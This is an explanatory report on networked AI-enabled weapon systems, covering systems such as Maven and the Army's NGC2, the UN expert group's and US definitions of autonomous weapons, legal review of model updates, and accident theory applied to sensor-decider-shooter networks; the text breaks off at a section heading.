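# Networked AI weapon systems: failure, human control and predictability when sensors, deciders and shooters are dispersed

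## What a networked weapon system is

A networked weapon system consists of sensors, weapons, and people or software that make decisions, all on separate platforms and working together to find and attack targets. A radar on one hill may supply an aircraft's position, a computer in a command post may identify it, an officer somewhere else may approve an attack, and a launcher that never detected the aircraft may fire. A node is any sensor, computer, person or weapon that sends or receives data in the network. A decider is a node, human or software, that uses sensor data to choose a target, a weapon or the timing of an attack. A shooter, also called an "effector" in military texts, is a node that applies force.

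The more familiar picture of an autonomous weapon is a single machine that senses, selects and attacks a target without further human action. Some legal scholars have looked beyond single machines for years. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Liu, Van Rompaey and Maas, 2019) examined whether networked artificial intelligence was disrupting the battlefield. The single machine is still the easier place to begin, because it carries out every step of an attack itself.

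### The kill chain on one machine

Soldiers divide an attack into six steps, called the kill chain. They find a target by detecting that something is there, fix it by working out where it is, and track it by updating that position as it moves. They then target it, which means deciding whether to attack and with what, engage it by carrying out the attack, and assess the result.

A loitering munition, a flying weapon that searches an area for something to hit, can do nearly all of this alone. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes one that US developers tested after the 1991 Gulf War, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS). It was designed to hit mobile missile launchers, which fire and then drive off. A crew would send it up to 70 miles to a "kill box" of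 62 square miles. There its own sensor would find and follow objects, and a recognition program would compare each one with a stored library of approved targets. The munition would attack if it found a match, and only then. It could not do the last step, assessing the damage, because it would already have exploded.

People set limits on LOCAAS's targets, search area and flight time before launch. Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially as the search area or flight time grew. A data link would have let operators send the munition further instructions, but CNAS notes that it would also have raised the cost and created a new vulnerability. The link would have made the munition a node in a network rather than a self-contained weapon.

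### The same chain on many nodes

In November 2025 the US Army's 4th Infantry Division linked sensors, deciders and shooters across a network at Fort Carson, Colorado, in an exercise called Ivy Sting 2. The officers in charge described the set-up to reporters (U.S. Army, *Next Generation Command and Control*, 2025). A small drone and an observer on a hill watched a firing range. The drone's video went to a relay point and then to the cloud, where the staff who worked with the image-recognition models retrieved it. The models marked an old vehicle hulk as a tank, which generated a fire mission. A person looked at the target before anyone decided to fire. A platoon of three howitzers, about 100 metres apart, then fired, and the drone filmed the damage.

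So the finding took place on the hill and in the air, the identification on computers that drew the video from the cloud, the decision at a headquarters, and the engagement at guns that did not need a view of the target. Each handover required a message, which took time to arrive. *Battle Networks and the Future Force*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, gives about a quarter of a second for a signal to reach a high geostationary satellite and return, and over half a second if it needs several such hops. The round trip to a low-orbit satellite takes about a hundredth of a second. A half-second delay matters little against a parked tank, but an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second covers 125 metres in that time. The network's track of the aircraft (the running record of its position, movement and presumed identity) therefore arrives out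 of date unless software predicts ahead.

A node can have more than one job. The E-3 AWACS aircraft, for example, is both a sensor and a processing centre, because it carries a radar and the computers and crew that interpret the radar's data.

"Chain" also suggests a fixed set of parts in a fixed order. In a second brief in the same series, CSIS (2021) prefers the term "kill web" for a network in which any suitable sensor, decider and shooter can join into a kill chain as needed. The drone at Fort Carson had only 30 to 40 minutes of useful flying time in the thin, windy air. In a kill web, the observer on the hill, another drone or a satellite can take over when the drone lands, and a different gun may fire. Two attacks a few minutes apart may therefore pass through different sets of nodes. Several steps can also run in parallel.

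### From SAGE to kill webs

Networks that link sensors to weapons are about seventy years old. The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE) directed the air defence of the continental United States from the late 1950s. It took reports from radars around the country's edges, turned them into tracks without human help, and showed operators which defences were within range. The operators ordered the attack. Later, according to CNAS, SAGE could send updates directly to the shooters with no person in between. In 1956 the Navy began work on a smaller system of this kind for its task forces, the Naval Tactical Data System. By the 1980s the Army's Patriot missile batteries and the Navy's Aegis ships had automatic modes for raids too large for operators to handle. A crew supervised these modes and could override them.

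In the 1990s and 2000s the Pentagon tried to extend the idea from air defence to all US forces, under the name "network-centric warfare". Proponents wanted computers and communications to give those forces what the Congressional Research Service's *Network Centric Operations* (2007) calls "a shared awareness of the battle space". An article from AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, proposed treating every computer, sensor, radio, weapon and soldier as a node, and concentrating effects rather than troops. It listed vulnerability to information attack first among the pitfalls.

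Practice lagged far behind. In 2021 the Air Force's two newest fighters, the F-22 and the F-35, still could not communicate directly, and the service was using a U-2 spy plane with a special radio payload as a go-between. The CSIS brief on battle networks attributes this to a habit of buying better aircraft and ships while neglecting what connects them. That year the defence secretary signed a strategy for Joint All-Domain Command and Control, while the Army, Navy and Air Force each pursued its own network. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had a more radical version, Mosaic Warfare, in which commanders could rapidly combine cheap sensors and command nodes for each task.

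The current label, CJADC2, adds "Combined" to include allies. It stands for the aim of connecting all US sensors, weapons and decision-makers on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. That aim is still partly unmet. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide the work. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) reported that a March 2026 memo by Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg put artificial intelligence at the centre of the effort.

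### What trained models add

SAGE and early decision-support systems followed rules that programmers had written. Decision-support systems are software that recommends targets or actions to a person who formally decides. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces them to the 1970s, when they ran on elaborate decision trees. Developers have since moved from writing rules to training models on large amounts of data. A node whose behaviour comes from such training is a learning component, whether or not it keeps learning in use.

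The main reason for the change was the amount of imagery. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of the company's pictures. A programmer can't write out rules for what a tank looks like from every angle, in every light and half under a net, but a model can learn a usable approximation from examples.

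What a trained node does depends on the examples it learned from. At Fort Carson the division spent a week training models to label old hulks as tanks, which suited the range but would be poor training for a real battlefield full of wrecks. Soldiers in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a Georgetown University case study (Probasco, 2024), describe an algorithm that performed worse when the weather changed, until they and the developers improved it. Learning components also change often. The developers in that study worked in 90-day cycles, and Joseph Welch, the Army official in charge of the Colorado programme, has said that soldiers' responses to recommendations are a form of training. Engineers can work out when a written rule applies by reading it, at least while there are few rules, but they have to test a trained model to find out what it will do, and test it again after each update.

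Fielded software usually combines trained models with rules written by people. MetaConstellation, a product of the data company Palantir, uses trained models to identify objects in images and interpret text, then sends an alert when the results meet a condition the user has written. Wood and colleagues take this description from the company and warn that journalists tend to repeat Palantir's marketing without scrutiny.

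A weapon system can be networked without being autonomous. In ordinary terms, the difference depends on who picks the target. With decision support, a program suggests targets and a person chooses. US policy calls a weapon "semi-autonomous" if it homes in on a target, or a specific group of targets, that a person selected beforehand, and "autonomous" if, once active, it selects and attacks targets that no person has designated. The legal definitions are more contested. The same recognition model could be used in any of these arrangements. For example, its output could go to an analyst's screen to support a decision, or straight to a launcher with no human decision in between.

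### Four systems as they stand in 2026

#### Maven Smart System

Maven is the largest of these. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Palantir is its main contractor. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives the fullest public account. One deployment, at US Central Command, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Vision models put boxes around possible targets in live satellite or drone pictures, and analysts check the labels. An algorithm then proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons for a given target, and the user can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result.

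Maven's learned parts are its vision models and a language model that answers questions and looks for patterns across thousands of detections. Fixed rules limit the data each person can see, and shape their display, by role and clearance. The CSIS account leaves open whether the ranking of weapons comes from training or from written rules, which matters to anyone trying to predict the ranking. People validate the system's output, choose between options and give the orders. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that sharing a picture and commanding forces are "two fundamentally different things". The official added that Maven, as an official programme, could in theory move from the first to the second, with the platform running targeting instead of handing it to people for review.

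The Maven Smart System has spread quickly. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that every US regional command already had it by March. An agreement of 1 October opened it to the whole Marine Corps, including reserves, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

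#### Next Generation Command and Control

The Army's Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2, is the system used in the Colorado exercises. It extends to forward observers and gun crews, whereas Maven began with intelligence analysts. It is built on a common data layer, a shared store and format that lets the Army add a new sensor or weapon without rebuilding everything else. In May 2026 the division tested it across a wide training area with more than 160 field computers, 2,500 devices and 40 applications, under simulated electronic and cyber attack. On 30 September the Army gave the defence company Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years to move NGC2 from experiment to fielding, starting with I Corps, whose units are spread around the Indo-Pacific (Military Times, *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army’s next-gen battlefield command system*, 2026).

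Target recognition uses trained models. *How NGC2 Is Expanding the Battlefield Network at Ivy Sting 2* (ASDNews, 2025) reports that soldiers train and deploy some of these models themselves, using Striveworks software and working alongside industry engineers, though the article reads like the company's own account. The data layer uses fixed formats, and the Army presents its artillery software as a tool for processing fire missions, not as a trained model. The commander decides whether to order a fire mission (Heininger, 2025, *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*), and a fire support officer sends it to the guns (Bailey and Walker, 2026, *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale*). All three write for the Army or its suppliers. The division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, gave the most candid account. He told reporters in 2025 that the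 recognition model had so far worked against one target whose position the soldiers roughly knew, and that he had no figure for how much faster it made them.

#### Delta and armed swarms

Ukraine's Delta system has developed during a war between two regular armies. It puts reports from drones, satellites and human observers on one digital map, so that one unit can strike what another has found. Machine-learned image recognition marks vehicles in some of the video. Fixed permissions govern how the map is shared, and people choose the targets.

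In an armed drone swarm, every shooter is also a sensor and, in part, a decider. The nearest older weapon is the American CBU-105, a bomb that releases 40 small munitions, each of which uses laser and infrared sensors to pick out an armoured vehicle. US forces used it in Iraq in 2003. Its munitions did not share information with each other. CNAS expects newer ones to share target information after launch and divide the targets among themselves, which would make up for losses on the way and allow smaller salvos. In such a design, target recognition would be learned and the limits of the search area would most likely be fixed. A person would choose the group of targets and launch the weapons, but nobody would choose which drone hits which vehicle.

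### The advocates' case

Officials put speed first in nearly every statement. Dan Driscoll, the former Army secretary, has argued that whichever side senses, processes and strikes fastest will win, and that moving too slowly is the greater danger. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says that staff used to move a target by hand through eight or nine systems and now use one. The best-known figure comes from exercises of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, where, by Probasco's account, a cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the output of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000. This compares an exercise with a war and counts output, not mistakes, but those limits probably don't account for all of the hundredfold difference in staff.

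The humanitarian argument for networked weapons is that they could reduce misidentification. CNAS cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan which found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties US forces inflicted, and that human operators made most of those errors. A network can combine several views of an object and flag things for people who are tired from watching screens. The CNAS paper suggests that better data fusion might have prevented the USS *Vincennes* from shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The Afghan figures show that people often misidentify targets, which leaves a great deal of room for improvement, but they do not measure how often a trained model would do so in the same conditions.

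Advocates also say networking helps forces survive. A headquarters that once had to park its vehicles together to share one data connection can now give each its own satellite terminal and spread out. Guns can move further apart, and a drone can take the forward observer's place on an exposed hill. Ellis wants "multiple ways to move the data", so that losing one radio does not stop the division. A launcher can also stay well back and hit targets that are out of its sight.

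The broader claim that a network has no single point of failure holds only for the parts that have backups. Maven's language functions relied on one supplier, Anthropic, until a contract dispute in 2026 led the Pentagon to order its vendors to remove the company's models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, conceded that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not simply switch on another.

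### An example network

A small invented network makes such claims easier to check. It defends a town against drones and aircraft, and it has ten machine nodes:

- Three sensors (a long-range radar, a short-range radar and a thermal camera) report what they detect, by fixed rules.
- One fusion model performs sensor fusion: it combines the three sets of reports into tracks and attaches a probable identity to each.
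- One target recommender scores the tracks and sends the most threatening to human approvers, who accept or reject each one.
- One weapon-assignment model takes the approved targets and picks a launcher and a moment for each.
- Four launchers fire when the order arrives.

The three models are learning components. The approvers, who are not among the ten, sit between the recommender and the assignment model. They see only what the recommender sends them, so a track with a low score never reaches them. They do not choose the launcher.

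Suppose that each machine works 95 percent of the time when the town needs it, that failures are independent, and that the people and the radio links never fail. The chance that at least one sensor works is 1 − 0.05³, or 0.9999, and the chance for the launchers is even higher. But the three models have no spares, and the chance that all of them work is 0.95³, or 0.857. The network can therefore complete an attack about 86 percent of the time. The extra sensors and launchers help, since a chain with one sensor, the same three models and one launcher would complete an attack only 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵). Adding a spare for each model would raise the network's figure to 99 percent, provided that the spare does not share the original's flaws.

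There are twelve ways to pair a sensor with a launcher here, and all twelve run through the same three models. The example network differs from a lone loitering munition as follows:

| | Single-platform autonomous weapon | Networked weapon system |
|---|---|---|
| Where data come from | Its own sensors, plus the target library and limits that people load before launch | Many sensors on other platforms; the shooter may never detect the target itself |
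| Who decides | People set the target type, area and duration; the machine picks the target | Several people and programs, each with a part of the decision |
| What people can shut off | The whole weapon if it has a link; without one, only the limits set at launch | Any node or link they can reach; the rest may carry on by another route |
| Who sees the whole | The team that built and tested the machine | Possibly nobody; each user sees what role and clearance allow |

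## Where one weapon system ends and another begins

Without its human approvers, the example network would send the recommender's choices straight to the weapon-assignment model. The network could then find, choose and attack an aircraft without human intervention, but no single node would do all three. The radars detect aircraft but can't fire, the recommender ranks tracks but doesn't detect them, and the launchers fire when ordered to. An inspector who examined the ten machines separately would find sensors, computers and launchers, none of which is an autonomous weapon by itself.

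Somebody therefore has to decide which parts count as one weapon. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) reviewed national manuals and found broad agreement that a weapon system is a weapon plus whatever it directly needs to operate, such as sensors, launchers, computers and communications links. The manuals treat platforms differently. The US Navy's handbook leaves out launch platforms, while Swiss rules extend legal review to platforms that can deploy weapons. NATO's glossary, quoted in Lundgren and Wood's *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), also includes personnel. These definitions work best when the same parts always belong together, as a launcher and its own radar do.

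### The United Nations draft of December 2025

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts or bans particular arms. From 2024 to 2026, its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) worked on a "rolling text", which the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised as talks went on. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of 18 December 2025, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a "functionally integrated combination" of at least one weapon with technological components. The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, and to perform these tasks "without intervention" from a human operator.

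The word "combination" deals with the inspector's problem because it allows the functions to be in different parts. From 2014 to 2023, delegates had spoken only of a "weapon system" and, as Sari observes, left this possibility implicit.

The phrase "functionally integrated" determines which components belong to a weapon system. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari takes it to cover components that the weapon needs in order to operate. His counterexample is a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The station is not part of the weapon system because the battery can fire without the data. In the example network, all three models are part of the system because no launcher gets an order unless all three work. The sensors are harder to classify. The network needs at least one, but any of them will do, so no particular sensor is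 strictly necessary. The sensible reading includes all three sensors on the basis that the network needs sensing, whichever machine supplies it.

"Engage" is the easiest of the three verbs to interpret. It means using force, and Sari found no proposal in the GGE that made it optional, so software that only finds and ranks targets falls outside the definition. "Select" is harder because armed forces choose targets in several steps. In NATO's procedure for planned attacks, staff list candidates, check the intelligence, confirm that each target is lawful and rank those that remain. The attacking crew then confirms that the object in front of it is the one on the list. A machine may do one or more of these steps. Sari's typical case is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that searches an area for radar signals, compares them with a library of hostile ones and attacks a match. The munition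 picks the individual radar, within a kind of target that people chose. The December draft counts such a weapon as autonomous because, under a note to the definition, a system still qualifies when an operator has set the target's parameters.

The last phrase, "without intervention", concerns what people do while the system carries out these tasks, so approving each target counts as intervention but setting a search area beforehand does not. The draft sets no minimum for how much thought an approval must involve.

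### What the experts adopted in September 2026

The group agreed its final report early on 5 September 2026. The report is dated 4 September, when the Chair proposed stopping the clock. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the text as non-binding and reports that 128 states are party to the convention. The definition in paragraph 25, which Sari quotes in his EJIL: Talk! post, now begins with "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be "capable of" performing the same three functions with fatal results, again without an operator intervening.

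A draft of June 2026 narrowed "functionally integrated" to describe the components alone, and the final text replaced it with "operating together". The Chair told delegations that the meaning was the same and that the new words avoided a term they might interpret in different ways. Sari doubts that the meaning is the same, because engineers integrate parts on purpose, while parts can operate together much more loosely. In a kill web, the set of machines that forms the weapon may change from one attack to the next, and it may be impossible to list them in advance. On the wording alone, Sari has the better case, since a weather station and a missile battery do operate together in the everyday sense. Negotiators of a later treaty could still follow the Chair's stated intention.

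The words "capable of" also widen the definition. According to a United Nations transcript, the Chair stated for the record shortly before adoption that they apply to everything after them. Neither the designers' intent nor a system's main function counts, and the group had considered and declined wording based on them. Lundgren and Wood object that many systems built only to destroy equipment can kill people, for example when debris from a target falls on a town. Sari worries that individual sensors could count as parts of a weapon just because they could contribute to an attack. The wording slightly weakens his objection, because the combination as a whole must have the capability, but the question would still arise for any sensor that could join such a combination.

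An exclusion first proposed in March 2026 takes a system out of the definition when the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack determine the specific target or group of targets. The Chair explained that a "group" means one that those people have picked out themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. If they name only a class of targets and the system finds the members, the definition still covers the system.

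Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the report, which also no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations or predictability.

### The dispute over "identify"

In 2014 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) listed acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking as separate functions. A year later it included the early steps in "select", which it defined as searching for or detecting a target, identifying it and tracking it. Since "select" then covers identification, listing "identify" separately adds nothing. Switzerland adopted the ICRC's wording unchanged. In 2018 Britain took a narrower view, holding that systems such as Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, can detect a target from parameters that people have set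 but can't both detect and select one by their own reasoning. Its definition would thus exclude automatic defences already in service.

Delegations then argued over the conjunctions between the verbs. The Congressional Research Service (2025) quotes the provisional consensus of November 2024, under which a system had to "identify and/or select" a target and then engage it, so either identifying or selecting was enough for the first step. The debate continued in September 2025, when delegations spent the session's last day on new ICRC wording for these functions (Varella, 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*). The December draft joined all three verbs with "and", and the final report kept that.

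Suppose human observers identify enemy trucks as they appear, and a program then picks which ones to hit and fires. This system is autonomous if the definition joins "identify", "select" and "engage" with "and/or". If the definition requires all three, the system's owner can argue that it doesn't qualify because people did the identifying. A munition that dives on the first radar matching its library would also be autonomous under "and/or". If all three verbs are required, a strict lawyer could say that the munition identifies and engages but never selects, because it never compares one radar with another. States that want broad rules therefore benefit from "or", or from the ICRC's broad sense of "select", while states that want to keep existing weapons outside the rules benefit from a list in which every item is required. Such a list is easier to exploit with a networked system, because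 an army can put a person at one step and automate the rest.

Identification also matters legally. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. According to Sari, the ICRC holds that people must complete this verification before they launch an autonomous weapon. He disagrees, arguing that the duty concerns the actual object under attack and so lasts until someone or something has identified that object. If a fusion model does the identifying, part of the verification then depends on the model.

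Sari thinks the dispute over "and" and "or" has received too much attention. People always contribute something, even if they only name the category of target, so neither identification nor selection is ever wholly automatic. He would base a definition on how people and machines divide the work. That suits a network better than a list of verbs, though it would be harder to write into a treaty.

### The American definition

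The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, usually called Directive 3000.09, governs US forces. Under its 2023 definition, which Lundgren and Wood quote, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone activates it, it can "select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator. The definition leaves out "identify" and does not require that the system be able to kill. It expressly includes systems that a supervisor can override.

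Semi-autonomous systems, as the Americans define them, can also identify targets fully automatically. Under a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress, such a system may acquire, track and identify possible targets by itself and cue them to operators, so long as it is "intended to only engage" targets or groups that an operator has already selected. The bill's test is intention, which the Chair in Geneva ruled out. Read literally, the American definitions put a weapon in both categories if it can choose its own targets but its owners intend to use it only against targets an operator has selected.

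American practice stays close to the older UN wording on where a weapon system ends. A US Army regulation counts both the weapon and the components required for its operation as part of the system.

| | UN draft, December 2025 | UN report, September 2026 | US definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts that count | Weapons and components that are functionally integrated | Weapons and components operating together | The weapon and components required for its operation (Army regulation) |
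| What the system does | Identifies, selects and engages | Is capable of all three | Selects and engages |
| Loss of life | Non-lethal use does not exclude a system | The system must be capable of causing it | Not required |
| People pick the specific target | No express exclusion | Outside the definition | Semi-autonomous |

### Hard cases

If the example network has its approvers back and they accept every recommendation, it is not autonomous under either the UN report or the US directive, as long as their approval counts as choosing the target. How much control they have when they approve so quickly is a separate question about human control. The phrase "capable of" complicates the classification, because if a technician can skip the approval step by changing one setting, the network is arguably already capable of choosing targets without approval.

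The Bullfrog, a gun that the US Marine Corps chose in 2026, raises the same problem. According to TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people*, it finds, identifies and tracks targets by itself, then waits for an operator's command to fire. Its maker says that software protections prevent fully autonomous attacks. The Chair's explanation leaves open whether a software lock is enough to remove that capability. If it is, a state can take almost any weapon out of the definition by adding a lock, but if it isn't, the definition covers many remote-controlled guns that have good recognition software.

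In the example network as it normally runs, people approve the target but not the weapon. The UN exclusion applies because a person determined the specific target, and US policy would call the arrangement semi-autonomous. Yet NATO's definition of targeting includes matching the response to the target, which a model does in this network. Its choices determine much of the danger to bystanders. If one launcher's warhead is dangerous within 20 metres and another's within 60, the second endangers nine times the area. The moment of firing also helps determine whether the wreckage falls on fields or houses.

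In the next case, one state's radar software picks out a vehicle and sends its position to another state's drone, which attacks whatever is there. To its owner, the drone resembles a missile flying to fixed coordinates, which Sari lists among the weapons that do not select targets, and the radar's owner regards the radar as only a sensor. Together the radar and drone identify, select and engage a target, so the UN wording can treat them as one lethal autonomous weapon system, which neither state owns as a whole. If an officer in the first state, rather than the software, picked the vehicle, the exclusion may apply, but only if she counts among those planning or deciding on the attack. That is doubtful if she only reported what she saw.

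A kill web can also assemble a network for one engagement and then dissolve it. The parts are clearly "operating together" during the attack, but under the December draft a state could have argued that nobody had integrated them. Lawyers are supposed to examine a weapon before anyone uses it, and this one doesn't exist until the attack. They also can't examine every possible combination in advance. With 20 sensors, 5 deciding programs and 30 launchers, there are 3,000 chains of one each, which would take more than eight years to review at one a day. Lawyers could instead review the rules for which nodes may join and which connections must pass through a person.

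### How wide to draw the boundary

Liu, Van Rompaey and Maas argued in 2019 that a focus on discrete "killer robots" overlooks networked artificial intelligence. The example network supports their argument. A rule written for self-contained machines would cover the Harpy but not the ten nodes, although the aircraft's crew would face much the same danger from either. It would also focus on the launcher, the part with the least influence over who gets attacked. The recommender has far more influence because it determines what the approvers see. The word "combination" in the UN text partly addresses this problem.

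The opposite worry is that too broad a definition would count every command system as a weapon. Satellites, weather stations and message servers all contribute to attacks. Lundgren and Wood argue that if a weapon system is anything in a larger military system that selects and engages targets, individual soldiers qualify, and so might a chatbot that picks foreigners on social media and sends them propaganda. A category that includes both a missile-armed drone and a chatbot is not much use to a regulator. Lundgren and Wood propose a simple basic definition, to which each regulator adds terms for the weapons and uses it wants to cover.

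Most governments and lawyers have so far not treated decision-support systems as autonomous weapons. Some have argued that such systems raise similar concerns and belong in the Geneva talks, and SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives Israel's reported use of them in Gaza as an example. But SIPRI concluded that the definition in the rolling text would not cover them. In a 2025 SIPRI comparison, which Sari cites, Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun separate the two by function: decision-support systems inform a human decision, whereas autonomous weapons apply force. They also name reliability as a core risk for AI-enabled targeting, and unreliable software can mislead the person approving a strike as well as misdirect a launcher. Sari accepts the functional distinction and writes that decision-support software has at least one layer of human decision between its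 output and any use of force.

His own examples show how thin that layer can be. He classes Maven as decision support, along with Israel's Habsora, which cross-checks intelligence to suggest targets, and Anduril's Lattice, which combines sensor data into a common picture. But Anduril advertises Lattice as connecting thousands of sensors and effectors to speed up kill chains, and without human approval the same software would be part of a weapon.

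Sari also expects autonomous weapons to do only the last steps of target selection, partly because they can't carry as much computing power as a headquarters has. But a networked weapon can use remote computing power, as the howitzers at Fort Carson did when they relied on recognition models running elsewhere.

A narrower test would avoid most of the absurd results by counting a node as part of the weapon only if its output helps determine what the weapon attacks, or when, with no person deciding in between. The weather station would count only if its data could trigger a launch. But identical software would be a weapon component in one brigade and an office tool in another if they had connected it differently, and purchasing departments do not usually track how units connect their software.

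### Legal review of a network and its updates

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges its parties to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The scope of that review depends on where the weapon system ends. If each node is a separate system, lawyers review the launcher, from which they can learn little about what it will hit, and may never examine the fusion model, which isn't a weapon by itself. If the combination is the weapon, they have to review the models together with the launcher. Sari warns that the phrase "operating together" could include assets that are neither weapons nor means of warfare, and he finds it unclear whether the states intended that.

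States do not share one standard here either. Before the September report was adopted, Türkiye, which is not a party to the protocol, stated for the record that each state would carry out reviews under its own obligations.

The December 2025 draft addresses software changes most directly. It says states "should" review any modification that significantly affects how a system identifies, selects or engages targets, or the system's expected effects. By that test, a change at one node can require a new review. Retraining the fusion model usually would, because it alters how the system identifies targets, and so would changing how the assignment model picks launchers. A new screen layout probably wouldn't, unless it changed what the approvers notice.

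The size of a change to one node does not reliably predict its effect on the network. Suppose the recommender forwards every track that the fusion model rates at least 50 percent likely to be hostile. An update raises the rating for one type of light aircraft from 45 to 55 percent. The developers may consider this minor, but the network used to ignore all of those aircraft and now recommends every one for attack. A reviewer who looked only at the fusion model would have no reason to notice this effect, because the threshold is in the recommender.

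The other difficulty is how often the models change. If each of the three models follows the 90-day cycle that Probasco described, the network receives about twelve updates a year. A legal team that needed a month to review each one would be reviewing updates all year. Soldiers who train recognition models in the field, as the division did in Colorado, can change the identification function within a week, far from any weapons lawyer. A model that kept learning in combat would have no fixed version to review. Lundgren and Wood think such a weapon almost certainly could not pass the testing that the law requires.

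A state could reduce the review workload by approving a range of behaviour in advance and sending back for review only updates that take the system outside that range. Engineers would then have to show that an update keeps the behaviour of the whole network within the range.

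## Accidents that come from interaction

To show that an update keeps a whole network within approved limits, engineers have to know what its nodes do together, which testing them one at a time doesn't show. Emergent behaviour is behaviour of the whole network that arises from interaction between its nodes and that no node shows alone. It can be useful. For example, the example network can hit an aircraft that the launcher never detected, which none of its ten machines could do separately. Emergent behaviour need not be mysterious, though people often use "emergent" to suggest that it is.

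### Surprising behaviour and underivable behaviour

Suppose that each radar in the example network can misplace an aircraft by up to 150 metres and still meet its specification. In its makers' tests, the fusion model treats reports less than 250 metres apart as one aircraft. If the long-range radar places a friendly aircraft 150 metres too far north and the short-range radar places it 150 metres too far south, their reports are 300 metres apart, and the fusion model records it as two tracks. If the recommender gives close pairs a higher score, because attackers in its training data often flew in pairs, the friendly aircraft moves up the approvers' list.

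This would surprise the crew, but anyone with all three specifications could have predicted the double track by adding 150 and 150. Such behaviour goes unnoticed because different firms wrote the specifications and nobody had the job of adding the figures.

Other behaviour follows from the nodes just as strictly, but in practice the only way to find it is to simulate the system step by step. The philosopher Mark Bedau called this "weak emergence" in 1997. If each of ten nodes can be in ten relevant conditions, there are 10¹⁰ combinations, and a simulator that checked 1,000 a second would need about 116 days. With twenty nodes there are 10²⁰, which would take about three billion years, even without counting the different orders in which events could happen. Engineers can sometimes rule out a behaviour without searching, for example with a switch that cuts power to every launcher and so stops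 them from firing in any combination.

After an accident, investigators know which combination occurred and can usually trace how it led to the accident. This makes the accident look more predictable than it was beforehand, when people had no reason to pick that combination out of billions.

### Perrow's two dimensions

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of such accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island. He sorted systems along two dimensions.

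One is how the parts interact. In a linear system, parts affect each other in an expected and visible order, as on an assembly line. In a complex system, they can also affect each other in sequences that nobody planned and that operators can't see or can't quickly understand. This often happens where one part serves several others, as the fusion model does.

Perrow's other dimension, coupling, is how quickly and directly a change in one node forces changes in others. A tightly coupled system has little slack, and its steps must follow in a fixed order. Perrow classed dams as tightly coupled but linear, universities as complex but loosely coupled, and nuclear plants as both complex and tightly coupled. In systems that are both, he argued, serious accidents are bound to happen eventually, because a failure spreads before the operators can work out what is happening. Adding safety devices may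 not help, since each one adds interactions. Such systems are also hard to manage, because complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central control.

How tightly a network is coupled depends on the time available as well as on the wiring. Suppose the example network has to intercept an aircraft at least 10 kilometres from the town. The aircraft flies at 250 metres a second, the machines need 10 seconds, and the missile flies for 20. If the radar detects the aircraft at 40 kilometres, the network has 120 seconds in all, which leaves the approvers 90, enough to telephone the airfield. If a hill hides the aircraft until it is 20 kilometres away, the same network has 40 seconds, which leaves the approvers 10.

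Perrow's theory explains why operators can't keep up with some accidents, but he gave no scale for measuring interactive complexity or coupling. An analyst can always classify a system as complex and tightly coupled after it has failed, so the theory is hard to test.

### Leveson's accidents without broken parts

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is less fatalistic. She built her accident model on systems theory to move beyond blame and help engineers prevent the next accident. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), a thesis Leveson supervised, summarises her view that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Components that all work as specified can still interact in a way that kills someone.

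In her model, safety is an emergent property, and engineers maintain it by enforcing constraints on what the parts may do. Each controller, whether a person or a program, acts on a picture of what it controls. Accidents mostly happen when that picture no longer matches reality. A controller may then give an unsafe order, fail to give a necessary one, or give the right order at the wrong time.

### One unsafe order in the example network

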